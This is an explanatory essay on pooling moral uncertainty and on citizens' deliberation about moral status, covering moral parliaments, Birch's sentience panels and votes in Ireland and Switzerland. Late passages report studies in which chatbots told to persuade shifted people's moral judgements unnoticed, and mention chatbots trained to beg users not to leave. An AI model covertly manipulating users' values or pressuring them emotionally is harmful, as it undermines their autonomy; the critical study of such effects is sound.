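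When several deals would benefit everyone, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point (the outcome if there is no deal). For example, a deal with gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beats one with gains of 2 and 6 (product 12). Multiplying all of one side's numbers by ten would make every product ten times larger and leave the choice unchanged, so a theory can't gain influence by uniformly raising the stakes it assigns to every issue.

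The outcome depends on which issues the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person who faces two choices and has equal credence in two theories. One choice matters much more under the first theory, and the other matters much more under the second. If she considers the choices together, the method follows each theory on the choice that matters most under it. If she considers them separately, no trade is possible, and the method recommends a coin toss for each. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider together all the choices they can make now. A legislature could do the same, but whoever decided what went into a bill would also decide which trades were possible.

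A parliament that votes on pairs of options can also produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Newberry and Ord count this as a major defect. Suppose three equal blocs must choose between a ban on prawn farming, a rule requiring stunning, and no rule. Animal advocates prefer them in that order. Moderates prefer stunning, then no rule, then a ban. Farmers prefer no rule, but would rather take compensation for a ban than pay for stunning equipment. The ban then beats stunning, stunning beats no rule, and no rule beats the ban, each by two blocs to one.

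### When the delegates are real people

In one person's moral parliament, a view gets 10 of 100 delegates if she thinks it is 10 per cent likely to be right, whereas in a society's parliament it would normally get them if 10 per cent of people held it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), who use the idea to train AI agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, let the designer set the shares from personal belief or from a survey of the people affected. But a parliament based on popularity may be fair to voters and still be a poor guide to what people owe prawns.

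Counting how many people hold each view also hides their doubts. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora each send 100 delegates to decide whether sentience suffices for protection. If they divide their delegates according to their credences, 230 of the 300 vote yes, or 77 per cent, which matches the linear pool. If each person must instead assign all their delegates to the view they find more likely, the vote leaves out the 10 per cent doubt that Ben and Cora each have.

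Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates are honest and never discover that the lottery is a pretence, but real delegates would find out. A majority of 60 that knows it will win every vote has no reason to concede anything, so a society that wants bargaining needs a real alternative to majority rule. A genuine lottery would work, but it might sometimes enact a policy that hardly anyone supports. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the law would be easier to accept, and it would give the 40 animal delegates bargaining power because they could block changes. It would give the same power to 40 prawn farmers who want to keep the law as it is.

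Real delegates can also bluff about their priorities. The animal side could pretend to find organoid research abhorrent and demand both stunning and more space in the ponds in return for allowing it. The research side could pretend that stunning would ruin the farmers. If both push too far, the talks may fail even though a deal worth 10 points to each was available.

Ecoffet and Lehman found a related problem when they gave each moral theory a budget of votes to spend across several decisions. A theory with only a slight preference could spend its whole budget on its first choice, so a good compromise that was no theory's first choice could not win. They tried to prevent this by calculating each theory's preferences directly, but they note that genuine preferences are hard to get from people.

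Even so, there is a good case for deals between real people, which Toby Ord calls "moral trade". They can leave each side better off by its own standards even if the sides disagree about the probability. Some people will refuse, since someone who thinks organoid research is a grave wrong may not permit it in exchange for anything. The prawns also have no say in the bargain. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's formula would give them seats even if no voter cared about them. But in a parliament of views, their protection depends on how many people want it and what else those people want, so the animal side could give up prawn stunning in exchange for a ban on fur.

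## What can deliberation do that counting votes cannot?

A vote or a bargain takes people's opinions as they are. In deliberation, people exchange evidence and reasons before they decide, and some may change their minds. If Ada, Ben and Cora talked for long enough, they might come to share a credence in prawn sentience, instead of settling for an average that none of them believes.

The statistician Morris DeGroot developed the best-known mathematical model of such a discussion, and Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed a more philosophical version. As Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012) explain in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, each person in this model divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, including herself, according to how much she respects their judgement. She then replaces her credence with the weighted average of everybody's credences. Everyone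 repeats this averaging, keeping their own weights fixed, until their credences stop changing.

Suppose Ben and Cora weight all three members' credences equally, while Ada gives her own a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. After one round, Ada's credence is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.49.

| Round | Ada | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 49% | 24% | 24% |
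| 2 | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 42% | 36% | 36% |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The final 40 per cent is a linear pool of the original credences, with a weight of 0.625 on Ada's and about 0.19 on each of the others'. Ada gets most of the weight because Ben and Cora listen to her more than she listens to them. If each of them had weighted all three credences equally, they would have reached 24 per cent in one round. The process ends in agreement under quite weak conditions, but it fails if, for example, Ada and Cora both refuse to listen to anyone else.

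Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic because it amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. Martini and colleagues reply that this argument applies only to people who already accept the model, and gives even them no reason to average more than once. By the second round, Ben has already allowed for Ada's opinion and has learned nothing new about prawns. Further rounds count her opinion again and give her more influence for being stubborn. Lehrer and Wagner suggest that the later rounds could instead represent other knowledge, such as who is good at recognising experts. But the group would then also have to judge who is good at recognising people who recognise experts, and so on, which nobody can do.

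Martini and colleagues think the model works better for disagreements about preferences. If a friend holds out for a Thai restaurant, the others learn how much it matters to her and may reasonably give way. The weights then measure how much people care about pleasing one another. Such weights are a good basis for choosing a restaurant, but what people owe to prawns doesn't depend on how much Cora wants to please Ada. Stubbornness is also ambiguous, because it can come from a strong preference or from indifference to what others want.

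The model also leaves out the content of the discussion. In the model, Ben changes his estimate by the same amount whether Ada describes a new experiment or only repeats her own estimate.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Deliberation can help a group even if its members never agree. In the earlier example of a voting cycle, animal advocates most wanted a ban on prawn farming, and moderates most wanted stunning. Farmers most wanted no rule, but they preferred a ban with compensation to stunning.

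Suppose that after discussion the farmers judge the options by how strictly each regulates farming, so they now rank the ban last. The options then lie on a line from no rule, through stunning, to a ban, and each bloc likes an option less the further it is from the bloc's favourite. Stunning now beats both alternatives by two blocs to one, although no bloc has changed its first choice. Preferences that fit a line like this are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when everyone's preferences fit the same line and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

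In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether real discussions have this effect. They used nine Deliberative Polls, events that bring a random sample of the public together for a weekend. Researchers first interview the participants and send them balanced briefing materials. At the event, participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question panels of experts and policymakers, and then answer the same questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven.

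For each issue, List and colleagues found the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. In the prawn example, this share rises from two-thirds to all participants. It rose by an average of 10 percentage points across the 13 issues, but the size of the change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received. The last two columns divide participants by how much they knew at the end and leave out three of the low-attention issues.

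| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average change | Better-informed half | Less-informed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14 points | +21 | +13 |
| Moderate | 3 | +12 points | +13 | +10 |
| High | 3 | −1 point | +8 | −11 |

Participants might have been copying the rankings of politicians they liked. The larger gains among the better informed suggest that learning also played a part. Substantive agreement did not generally increase. First choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues, and on average they became slightly more scattered.

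Few people have thought much about how prawns die, so discussion could well bring order to their preferences. Embryo research has had decades of public argument, and the results for such high-attention issues are less encouraging. Critics of this research add that agreeing on one line along which to order the options is a lot to ask of a society with many outlooks. The farmers in the example had a good reason for their original ranking, since they cared more about money than about strictness. Whoever writes the briefing materials can help stunning win by encouraging people to see the question as one about strictness.

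### A panel of citizens

Birch wants citizens to deliberate about precautions, but not about whether an animal is sentient. His procedure has five steps:

1. Scientific experts judge whether the being is a sentience candidate, which requires, among other things, that its sentience be a realistic possibility.
2. Policymakers and their advisers publish a shortlist of feasible precautions. Interested groups can force them to add other feasible options.
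3. Organisers choose about 150 people by stratified random sampling, which draws people at random from different sections of the population so that the panel resembles the whole.
4. The panel decides whether to add members who can speak for groups that the decision would affect unusually badly. It then hears from scientists, lawyers, ethicists and the people affected.
5. Members apply four tests to each option, discussing them in groups of 10 to 25 and voting together. They also vote on the final recommendations, which go to elected politicians.

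The meeting takes about six days. Its size is a compromise, because good discussion needs a group about as large as a jury, while pollsters prefer samples of at least 1,000. If 55 per cent of the public would support stunning after a week of deliberation, a random panel of 150 would have about a one-in-ten chance of having a majority against it. Other theorists have suggested 300 or 450 members.

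A randomly selected panel may leave out small minorities. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a 22 per cent chance of having no member on a panel of 150, and prawn farmers are far rarer. Even if two farmers were selected, at least eight of the ten discussion groups would have none. Organisers could invite farmers as expert witnesses, but Birch thinks they could fairly object that they need a vote and not just a hearing. He therefore lets the panel recruit enough farmers for every group to include one.

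### Four tests for a stunning rule

Most farmed prawns are penaeids, which Birch classes as investigation priorities rather than sentience candidates, so a panel would not currently assess them. Suppose new experiments persuade the experts to reclassify them as candidates, and the panel has to consider four options. The verdicts in the table are invented.

| Option | Permissible in principle? | Adequate? | Reasonably necessary? | Consistent? |
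|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute farmers for past slaughter | no | | | |
| Voluntary code of practice | yes | no | | |
| Ban prawn farming | yes | yes | no | |
| Require stunning | yes | yes | yes | yes, if crabs are included |

The test of permissibility in principle removes options that no circumstances could justify. Prosecuting farmers for killings that were legal at the time would violate the right not to face retrospective criminal laws, which international law treats as absolute. Very few proposals should fail this test. A ban on prawn farming, for example, would restrict people's livelihoods, but the law often allows such restrictions when they are a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The panel can also reject a lawful option that departs too far from shared moral values.

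An adequate precaution reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if no permissible option can do that, by as much as any permissible option can. Experts estimate how much each option would reduce the risk. Birch wants them to state their confidence on the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which runs from very low to very high and reflects both the evidence and how far experts agree. For example, they might have high confidence that stunning shortens a prawn's death, and low confidence that most farms would follow a voluntary code. The citizens' panel then decides how much risk is acceptable.

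A precaution is reasonably necessary if it imposes no more harm or cost than it needs to be adequate. If stunning is adequate, a ban goes too far. In Birch's example, the European Union in 2018 banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies instead of banning all synthetic pesticides. He takes no side on whether the narrower ban was adequate. The panel should also reduce the costs that remain, for example by letting small farms share a stunning machine.

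The consistency test compares the precaution with how society treats similar risks. A rule that protected prawns but let restaurants boil crabs alive would need evidence to justify the difference. The panel may break with past practice if it can give reasons. It should also ask whether the rule would create a new risk. If stunning made local prawns so expensive that shops switched to imports from farms with worse methods, more prawns might suffer than before.

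The adequacy test can determine the result of the necessity test that follows it. If a panel decided that no risk of prawn suffering is acceptable, stunning would be inadequate and the ban would be the only adequate option. The ban would then pass the necessity test because no cheaper option would be adequate. Birch tries to prevent this by reminding the panel that ordinary life involves tolerating some risks. In practice, members have to consider the cost to farmers when they set the acceptable risk, although cost officially belongs to the necessity test.

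Voting test by test can mislead a panel in the same way as voting on reasons. Suppose 50 members think stunning does too little, 50 think it costs more than necessary, and 50 think it is inconsistent with the treatment of crabs. Stunning then passes every test by at least 100 votes to 50, although every member thinks it fails one of them. The panel can notice this when it takes the final vote on the recommendations.

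### Why not leave it to experts, parliament or a referendum?

Birch uses the phrase "tyranny of expert values" for cases where advisers' values determine a policy without democratic scrutiny. His example is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a moratorium on AI research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. The moratorium might prevent terrible suffering, but it might also sacrifice economic gains that would make many human lives easier. A computer scientist can estimate some of these consequences, but has no special authority to decide how much suffering outweighs how much prosperity.

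Birch doesn't think ethicists have that authority either. They know how moral positions relate to one another and can explain what is at stake in a choice, but he sees no reason to believe that they know the correct weights. A moral realist might disagree, but the argument about legitimacy still stands, because even a philosopher who knew the right answer would need authority to impose it.

Birch argues that elections give voters little control over questions about moral status. A party's manifesto covers hundreds of issues, and hardly anyone chooses a party for its position on crustaceans. Parties also have a strong incentive to favour people who can vote. Elected politicians still have authority, and Birch leaves the power to make laws with them. Panels would advise parliament on precautions, and parliament could accept, amend or reject the advice.

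A referendum would involve everyone and give the result more authority. But the evidence on sentience keeps changing, and a country can't hold a well-informed national debate every time a new study is published. Birch would reserve referendums for exceptionally important decisions, and suspects that one may eventually be necessary on welfare protection for AI.

### Policies that opponents can share

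A panel produces recommendations in a week, but some disagreements will last for decades. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (June 2026), Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel argue that ongoing deliberation across society must be central to handling disagreement about AI consciousness. They expect some people to form emotional bonds with AI systems and regard them as conscious, while others find the idea absurd.

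Deliberation could still lead such people to an overlapping consensus on policy. For example, a sceptic and a believer might both support a rule that forbids companies to train chatbots to beg users not to close the app. The sceptic might object that the begging manipulates lonely customers, while the believer might worry that staged distress would make real distress harder to recognise. Both could keep supporting the rule whatever scientists discovered about the chatbot, so their agreement is less fragile than the one Gita and Hugo had about the insect farm.

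Where no policy suits everyone, Bales and Gabriel hope for compromises that give every side something. For example, a company might be allowed to retire an old AI system if it stored a copy. The sceptic would accept a small burden she thought pointless, and the believer would know that nobody had destroyed the system for good. Compromises and shared policies could help society avoid both open conflict and disengagement.

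Deliberation of this kind is slow and hard to sustain. Bales and Gabriel think that mutual respect and "democratic hope" can support it. Hope seems to matter, because people who expect the other side never to change its mind have little reason to keep talking. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* predicts lasting disagreement. Such disagreement is compatible with an overlapping consensus, which doesn't require people to agree about consciousness, but it is a greater threat to hope and respect, because a long and bitter dispute tends to weaken both.

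### Why should everyone else accept the panel's answer?

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher whose argument Birch discusses, objects that panels ask the public to defer to conclusions it does not understand. Suppose a panel studies the evidence for a week and recommends a law making everyone vegan. The rest of the public has not heard the evidence and is not convinced. If parliament adopts the law anyway, it forces people to obey a law whose justification they don't accept. If parliament or a referendum makes its own decision, the politicians and voters will probably follow existing opinion, and the panel will have achieved little. It is also unclear whether the public ought to follow the panel, whose members may have been narrowly divided.

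Birch agrees that nobody should defer to a panel about compulsory veganism, but he thinks the example is unusually radical. He expects people to agree already that society should take proportionate steps to avoid causing suffering to sentience candidates, so his panels advise only on which steps are proportionate. Politicians have good reason to follow that advice unless it conflicts with the main policies they were elected on. If it does, as a moratorium on AI would for a government elected to invest in AI, a referendum may be the last resort.

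This reply works for a stunning rule, which changes how prawns die but barely changes what people eat. It would not work for a ban on prawn farming, which is closer to Lafont's example. So the panels have the least authority when they recommend the most change. That may be right for a democracy, but it limits what the panels can do for animals whose treatment would have to change a great deal.

### Can experts keep their values out of the science?

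In *Sentience and society*, a commentary on Birch's book, Wandrey and Halina argue that his framework takes too little account of values within science. This applies to the first step of his procedure, in which experts must decide how much evidence is enough to call an animal a sentience candidate. Their decision depends partly on whether they worry more about false positives or false negatives. Funders and researchers also decide which animals to study. Wandrey and Halina discuss ways to manage such values democratically.

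Birch accepts in his book that experts can't avoid some value judgements. Even with fixed definitions, they must decide whether to call a borderline probability "highly likely". He argues that these judgements won't dictate the policy, because citizens can ask the experts to explain them. That is reasonable once a panel is meeting, but if experts decide that farmed prawns are not sentience candidates, no panel meets and citizens can't question that decision.

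In *Sentience and the science-policy nexus*, a reply to Wandrey and Halina among others, Birch (2025) says his book is about what to do when a decision forces us to draw a pragmatic line between the sentient and the non-sentient. People draw such a line for a purpose, so the public has an interest in where it goes. One modest fix would be to let a panel ask for a second review of any animal the experts excluded, and to have the experts publish which animals would qualify under a stricter and a looser standard.

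### Agenda, competence, time and bias

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that panels could be both representative and well informed. In a single meeting of 150 members, it would take twelve and a half hours for everyone to speak for five minutes. In groups of 15 it would take an hour and a quarter, so Birch's small groups largely solve the problem of speaking time. The other practical objections are more serious.

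A panel can consider only a few options, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask who chooses them. Birch shares the worry, and thinks that the experts behind Climate Assembly UK gave its members a set of moderate options. He proposes publishing the list early and letting interested groups add to it. But these groups can add only feasible options, and someone has to decide what is feasible. A ministry that disliked a ban on prawn farming could call it unfeasible and keep it off the list without arguing against it.

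Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also say that most people would have to study for a long time to understand disputes about consciousness. Birch replies that the panel doesn't have to settle those disputes. Citizens know a lot about suffering, costs and what they can tolerate. They may be better than specialists at judging whether a farmer could accept the justification for a rule, since most farmers have no training in the science of consciousness.

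This division of labour is sensible, but the panel also needs to know how likely each animal is to be sentient, because how much cost is reasonable depends on it. "Sentience candidate" covers a wide range of probabilities, so a panel that heard only that crabs and insects were both candidates might recommend equally expensive precautions for both. Experts should therefore also tell the panel how far apart their own credences are, as long as they explain that these are opinions and not measurements.

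The burden could grow quickly, because each policy and each kind of being may need its own panel, which would have to meet again when the evidence changed. A country that reviewed three policies for each of 20 kinds of being every five years would need 12 panels a year, with 1,800 members in total. In a country of 60 million, that is about one person in 33,000. The demands on scientists would be harder to meet. A crustacean specialist might manage to attend every day of every panel on her subject, but the few experts on theories of consciousness would be asked to attend all 12 panels, which would take 72 days a year.

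Birch suggests simpler versions for smaller decisions. A university could hold its own panel on organoid research, and the ethics committees that already review animal experiments could use the four tests. Members of the public on these committees have told Birch that they can feel marginalised by the experts, and questions about values would at least give them a clear role. Someone with no time to consult anyone, such as a chef setting rules for a kitchen, could ask whether a panel would accept the decision, though Birch calls this a poor substitute for a real panel.

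Even a well-run panel is likely to favour humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think this fits badly with a framework meant to protect animals and AI systems from human mistakes. They imagine an alien visitor who knows our science and ethical theories and has to balance the interests of everything on Earth that might be sentient. The alien might give humans far less priority than a citizens' panel would.

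Birch replies that a panel can choose to add people who speak for animals or AI systems. He accepts that it might refuse, but he prefers leaving the choice to the panel over compulsory representation because the public needs confidence in the result. He says that we start as a society of humans trying to decide how to live, and that the choice to include others realistically has to come from us. This explains why people might obey a panel, but gives little reason to think the panel will be fair to prawns. A government could reduce the bias by requiring every panel to hear the strongest case for the animals, whether or not their advocates had a vote.

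Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that the obvious alternatives are also unappealing. Politicians, scientists and voters would all decide with human interests in mind, and doing nothing would leave the animals' treatment as it is.

### Does discussion change people's minds?

Conversations can change what people think about moral status, at least for a while. In an online experiment, 400 Americans rated how bad it would be to harm a chimpanzee or a "digital human", an exact computer simulation of a person. Each then had four exchanges with GPT-4o, a language model instructed to argue that harming one of the two was as bad as harming an ordinary human. On a scale where 100 means equally bad, the average rating rose from 44 to 57 for digital humans and from 84 to 88 for chimpanzees.

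The conversations did not bring people's ratings of digital humans closer together. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose from 36 to 39. For chimpanzees it fell from 22 to 20, perhaps because many people were already close to the top of the scale. Some participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers, since they saw their earlier ratings and knew what the model had argued for.

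*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment on moral judgements in general. Each of 53 people discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and four with one that was not. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The other chatbot had no effect. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them, and rated both chatbots equally convincing.

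The sample was small, but the result is worrying for anyone who wants to use chatbots to moderate public deliberation. If the same method can move people in either direction, changing their minds after a conversation is no evidence that their new view is better. A company with a financial interest in granting or denying AI rights could choose which way to move people.

People's views can also change without any discussion. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) asked internet users about 11 possible rights for advanced AI systems and robots. They opposed most of them at first, especially rights such as owning assets and entering contracts. Support rose when the researchers corrected common misconceptions about rights for non-human entities, and the wording of the rights also affected responses. If a panel changes its mind after a week of meetings, the cause might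 therefore be the information in its briefing pack rather than the discussion.

Evidence about how deliberation affects groups is more mixed than its enthusiasts sometimes suggest. In *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025), an interview about his research, Fishkin says that deliberation can reduce polarisation. But in a study he worked on with List and colleagues, agreement on first choices usually fell. Both can be true. Suppose everyone in one party supports stunning and everyone in an equally large rival party opposes it. If deliberation leaves each party evenly split, the gap between the parties disappears, but the public is still divided in half.

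It would help to know whether discussing moral status does anything that reading about it does not. Organisers could send a panel's briefing materials to a second random group of 150 people who never meet. They could ask both groups, before and after, how likely they think it is that prawns are sentient and what they think about stunning. If both groups' answers changed by the same amount, the country could save the cost of the meetings, though the public might be less willing to accept a rule that nobody had discussed.

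## What happened when citizens deliberated or voted on such questions?

Members of the public in Ireland, Switzerland and the UK have deliberated or voted on how the law should treat fetuses, apes and monkeys, and farm animals.

| Case | Who took part | Middle options? | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 people chosen at random | yes | 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons, most of them with a time limit | advice to parliament |
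| Irish referendum on abortion, 2018 | 2.16 million voters | no | 66% for letting parliament legislate | new constitutional clause |
| Basel-Stadt vote on primates, February 2022 | about 53,000 voters | no | 75% against | none |
| Swiss vote on factory farming, September 2022 | voters nationwide | no | 63% against | none |
| UK dialogues on genome editing, 2021 and 2022 | 41 and 80 members of the public | no ballot | written findings | none |

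### Ireland: an assembly and a referendum

In 1983 Irish voters, by 67 per cent to 33, added a clause to their constitution that gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's. Abortion was then lawful only when the woman's life was at risk. In 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, asked a citizens' assembly to consider the clause. Mary Laffoy, who chaired the assembly, described its work to a committee of the Oireachtas (2017). A polling company recruited 99 people to match the census by age, gender, social class and region. Over five weekends they heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy groups and six women affected by the clause. They also had a random sample of the more than 13,000 public submissions to read.

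Laffoy chose speakers who could be impartial, except on ethics. There, members heard a general introduction and then pro-life and pro-choice arguments about the moral status of the fetus and the woman's autonomy. The exception seems sensible, since a neutral expert on the moral status of the fetus would be hard to find.

Members voted in secret on the last weekend, after revising some of the ballot papers themselves. The official record (Citizens' Assembly, 2017) shows that they voted 79 to 12 against keeping the clause in full, and 50 to 39 for replacing or amending it instead of deleting it. By 51 to 38, they chose a replacement that would explicitly allow parliament to legislate on abortion and on any rights of the unborn and of the woman.

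The final ballot was more detailed, listing 12 specific grounds for abortion and then abortion with no restriction as to reasons. Members who supported abortion on a given ground could choose one of three time limits, according to newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017). The Irish news site Her.ie reported how many people took each position on abortion without restriction.

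| Position | Members |
|---|---|
| Never | 29 |
| Up to 12 weeks | 25 |
| Up to 22 weeks | 23 |
| No time limit | 4 |
| No opinion | 6 |

Fewer than a third of those with an opinion chose 12 weeks, but it was the median position. If members prefer whichever option is closer to their own, 12 weeks beats "never" by 52 to 29 and beats 22 weeks by 54 to 27. A ballot that offered only a ban or a 22-week limit would have left out the position most likely to win. Irish law now allows abortion in the first 12 weeks, and later if the woman's life or health is at risk or the fetus has a fatal abnormality.

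The assembly was deciding mainly about values. Birch argues that the ethics of abortion depends more on personhood and bodily autonomy than on when a fetus becomes sentient. Members never voted on the moral status of the fetus, but their votes on when to allow abortion give some evidence of their views. Support for allowing it was 99 per cent where there was a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life, 89 per cent after rape, 72 per cent for socio-economic reasons and 64 per cent without restriction. Someone who thinks a fetus has no moral status has little reason to distinguish between these cases, so about a third of the members probably thought that the fetus had a claim that only some reasons could outweigh. The time limits suggest that many of the rest gave a fetus more moral weight as it developed, although some may have wanted limits for medical reasons.

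The parliamentary committee that reviewed the assembly's recommendations wanted to remove the clause without replacing it, according to the Oireachtas's *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* (2017). The proposal put to voters was closer to the assembly's. As referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018* records, it replaced the clause with "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy". The Electoral Commission says every home received an independent guide to the proposal. In May 2018 voters approved the change by 1,429,981 to 723,632, or 66.4 per cent, on a turnout of 64 per cent.

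The referendum's 66 per cent and the assembly's 64 per cent came from votes on different questions, so their closeness doesn't show that the assembly predicted the result. The referendum was about letting parliament decide, while the assembly's 64 per cent was for abortion without restriction as to reasons. The closest match to the referendum is probably the assembly's first ballot, in which 87 per cent voted against keeping the clause in full. On that comparison, support for change was about 20 points higher in the assembly than in the electorate.

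Chance in selecting the members is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the wording might. Someone who wanted to allow abortion only after rape could say exactly that in the assembly, but in the referendum she had to choose between a ban she thought too strict and a power that parliament might use more freely than she liked. The five weekends may also have changed members' minds, but the ballots at the end can't show whether they did.

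Lafont objected that citizens' panels leave the public to either defer to conclusions it doesn't understand or ignore them. Ireland avoided the first problem because voters had the final say after a referendum campaign. The committee also didn't ignore the assembly; it used the assembly's recommendations as a starting point and agreed that the clause had to be removed. A panel can therefore help politicians decide what to put to the public, even if few voters read its report.

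### Switzerland: rights for primates

Swiss citizens can propose constitutional changes and force a vote on them by collecting signatures. In the canton of Basel-Stadt, the group Sentience launched an initiative in 2017 to give non-human primates a constitutional right to life and to bodily and mental integrity. The cantonal parliament declared the initiative invalid, but a cantonal court and then the Federal Supreme Court ruled it valid.

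Voters received an official booklet, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Darüber stimmen wir am 13. Februar 2022 ab* (2022), with arguments from both sides. The campaigners wrote that primates are highly intelligent and sentient, and that animal welfare law doesn't protect them enough because it also regulates how people may use, injure and kill them. The government replied that Switzerland already had one of the world's strictest animal welfare laws. It also thought rights for primates would blur the distinction between humans and animals, weaken human rights and put pressure on Basel's zoo.

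The booklet also explained that the initiative would do very little. The Federal Supreme Court had found that the new rights would bind mainly the canton and its municipalities, which kept no primates. Any effect on the zoo and private laboratories would be slight.

Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022) records 12,895 votes in favour and 38,150 against, on a turnout of 51 per cent. A person could vote no because she thought that fundamental rights belong only to humans, because she was worried about the zoo, or because she saw no point in a right that protected no actual monkey. The first reason is about values, the second about the law's drawbacks, and the third about what the law would in fact do. None of the government's printed arguments denied that primates can suffer. The result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of Basel's voters think a chimpanzee's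 interests don't count.

The question covered between 300 and 500 species, from gorillas to lemurs, and combined a right to life with a right not to be harmed. Voters who wanted to protect only great apes, or to forbid hurting monkeys but not killing them, had to accept or reject all of it. The cantonal authorities could have offered a counter-proposal but decided not to.

### Switzerland: factory farming

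Switzerland held a national vote in September 2022 on an initiative to ban factory farming. According to the campaign site massentierhaltung.ch (2022), the initiative called for animal-friendly housing, access to the outdoors, gentle slaughter, limits on the number of animals per barn, and the same rules for imports. Farms would have had up to 25 years to adapt.

Here too, the two sides hardly disagreed about whether the animals mattered, and the dispute was largely about the facts of Swiss farming and who would pay. According to oeku's *Pro und Contra Massentierhaltungsinitiative* (2022), the federal government shared the aim of protecting animals' dignity. It opposed the initiative because it believed that existing law already banned factory farming and protected each animal regardless of how many were kept together. It also expected considerable economic losses.

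Beobachter's *Darum gehts bei der Abstimmung* (2022), a magazine guide to the vote, reports that opponents also argued that anyone who cared could already buy organic products. This would leave the choice to each individual, an approach Birch rejected for crabs.

Polls were favourable a little over a month before the vote, according to Swissvotes, a University of Bern project on Swiss referendums, but 62.9 per cent voted no. BauernZeitung, a farming newspaper, reports that the initiative also failed to win the required majority of cantons. Media coverage had been mostly positive, but opponents had placed most of the newspaper advertisements. The advertising may have changed people's minds, or voters may have thought harder about prices as the vote approached. It is also easier to support better treatment of pigs in a poll than in a vote.

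The Swiss Parliament had considered a direct counter-proposal, which can appear on the ballot beside an initiative. But its *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Keine Massentierhaltung in der Schweiz (Massentierhaltungsinitiative)»* (2022) put only the initiative to the vote. Some of the 62.9 per cent who voted no might have supported stricter rules without the import controls, for example, but the vote didn't measure how many.

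### The UK: genome editing in farm animals

The two UK dialogues didn't end in a vote. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wanted to know what people thought about genome editing, the making of targeted changes to an animal's DNA, for example to help it resist a virus. Basis Social's *Online Public Dialogue on Genome Editing in Farmed Animals* (2021) describes three evening meetings with 41 people, just under half of whom had heard of the technology. The participants questioned specialists, including Birch and representatives of the National Farmers' Union and the campaign group Compassion in World Farming.

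At first, people mostly talked as consumers, about the price, quality and convenience of meat. As they began to think about animals instead of products, more of them asked what kind of farming the country should have. They were most willing to accept genome editing that improved the animals' welfare, as long as farming also became less intensive. Some experts describe genome editing as a faster form of selective breeding, but that didn't reassure the participants, who disliked what selective breeding had already done to chickens. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cited this reaction when it responded to the government's plans for regulating gene-edited organisms.

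The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue on genome editing in farmed animals* (2022) reports on a larger exercise, with 80 people and four online workshops. Participants were often undecided about when it was right to change the animal and when to change the farming system instead. Most tended to see changing the system as morally better but, in many cases, unrealistic. Open discussion allows that kind of answer, unlike a yes-or-no ballot, but it also leaves the minister without a decision.

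Birch took part in dialogues in both years and says they changed his mind. He had worried that the public wouldn't grasp the issues, or that experts would pass their own opinions on to participants and then hear them repeated as the will of the people. He found that participants deferred to the experts on science but disagreed with them on many questions of value. He was impressed that they saw how gene editing for disease resistance, which sounds benign, might help to entrench intensive farming.

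Birch also contrasts the public with the Council's own expert report, which repeatedly called intensive farming "entrenched" and gave this as a reason to consider changing the animals. He thinks the public is better placed to judge what is really entrenched. The 2022 findings only partly support him, because many participants also doubted that the system could change.

His testimony is useful because he started out sceptical, but he was one of the invited experts and judged the discussions by whether the conclusions seemed sensible to him. The dialogues also didn't test whether citizens can assess evidence of sentience, since nobody asked them to decide whether chickens or pigs can feel. They support the narrower claim Birch's panels depend on, that ordinary people can discuss values and costs intelligently once experts have explained the science.

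### Does a voter pay for being wrong?

Mises Wire's *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights*, an opinion piece, makes a more general objection to democratic decisions about moral status. It draws on public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. One vote almost never changes a result, so a voter who is wrong about whether AI systems can suffer faces no consequences for the mistake. But she may lose standing with her friends if they think she has sided with the other camp. She therefore has more reason to hold the opinion her group expects than to find out what is true.

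The usual reply is that panel members have time and responsibility that voters lack. The Irish assembly spent 80 hours in session, and its members had far more influence than voters did. If 88 members are each equally likely to vote either way, one more member's vote decides the result, by breaking a tie, about 8 per cent of the time. For the 2.15 million valid votes in the Irish referendum, the same calculation gives about 1 in 1,800. If each of the other voters is instead 51 per cent likely to vote one way, the chance stays at about 8 per cent in the assembly but falls to practically zero in the referendum.

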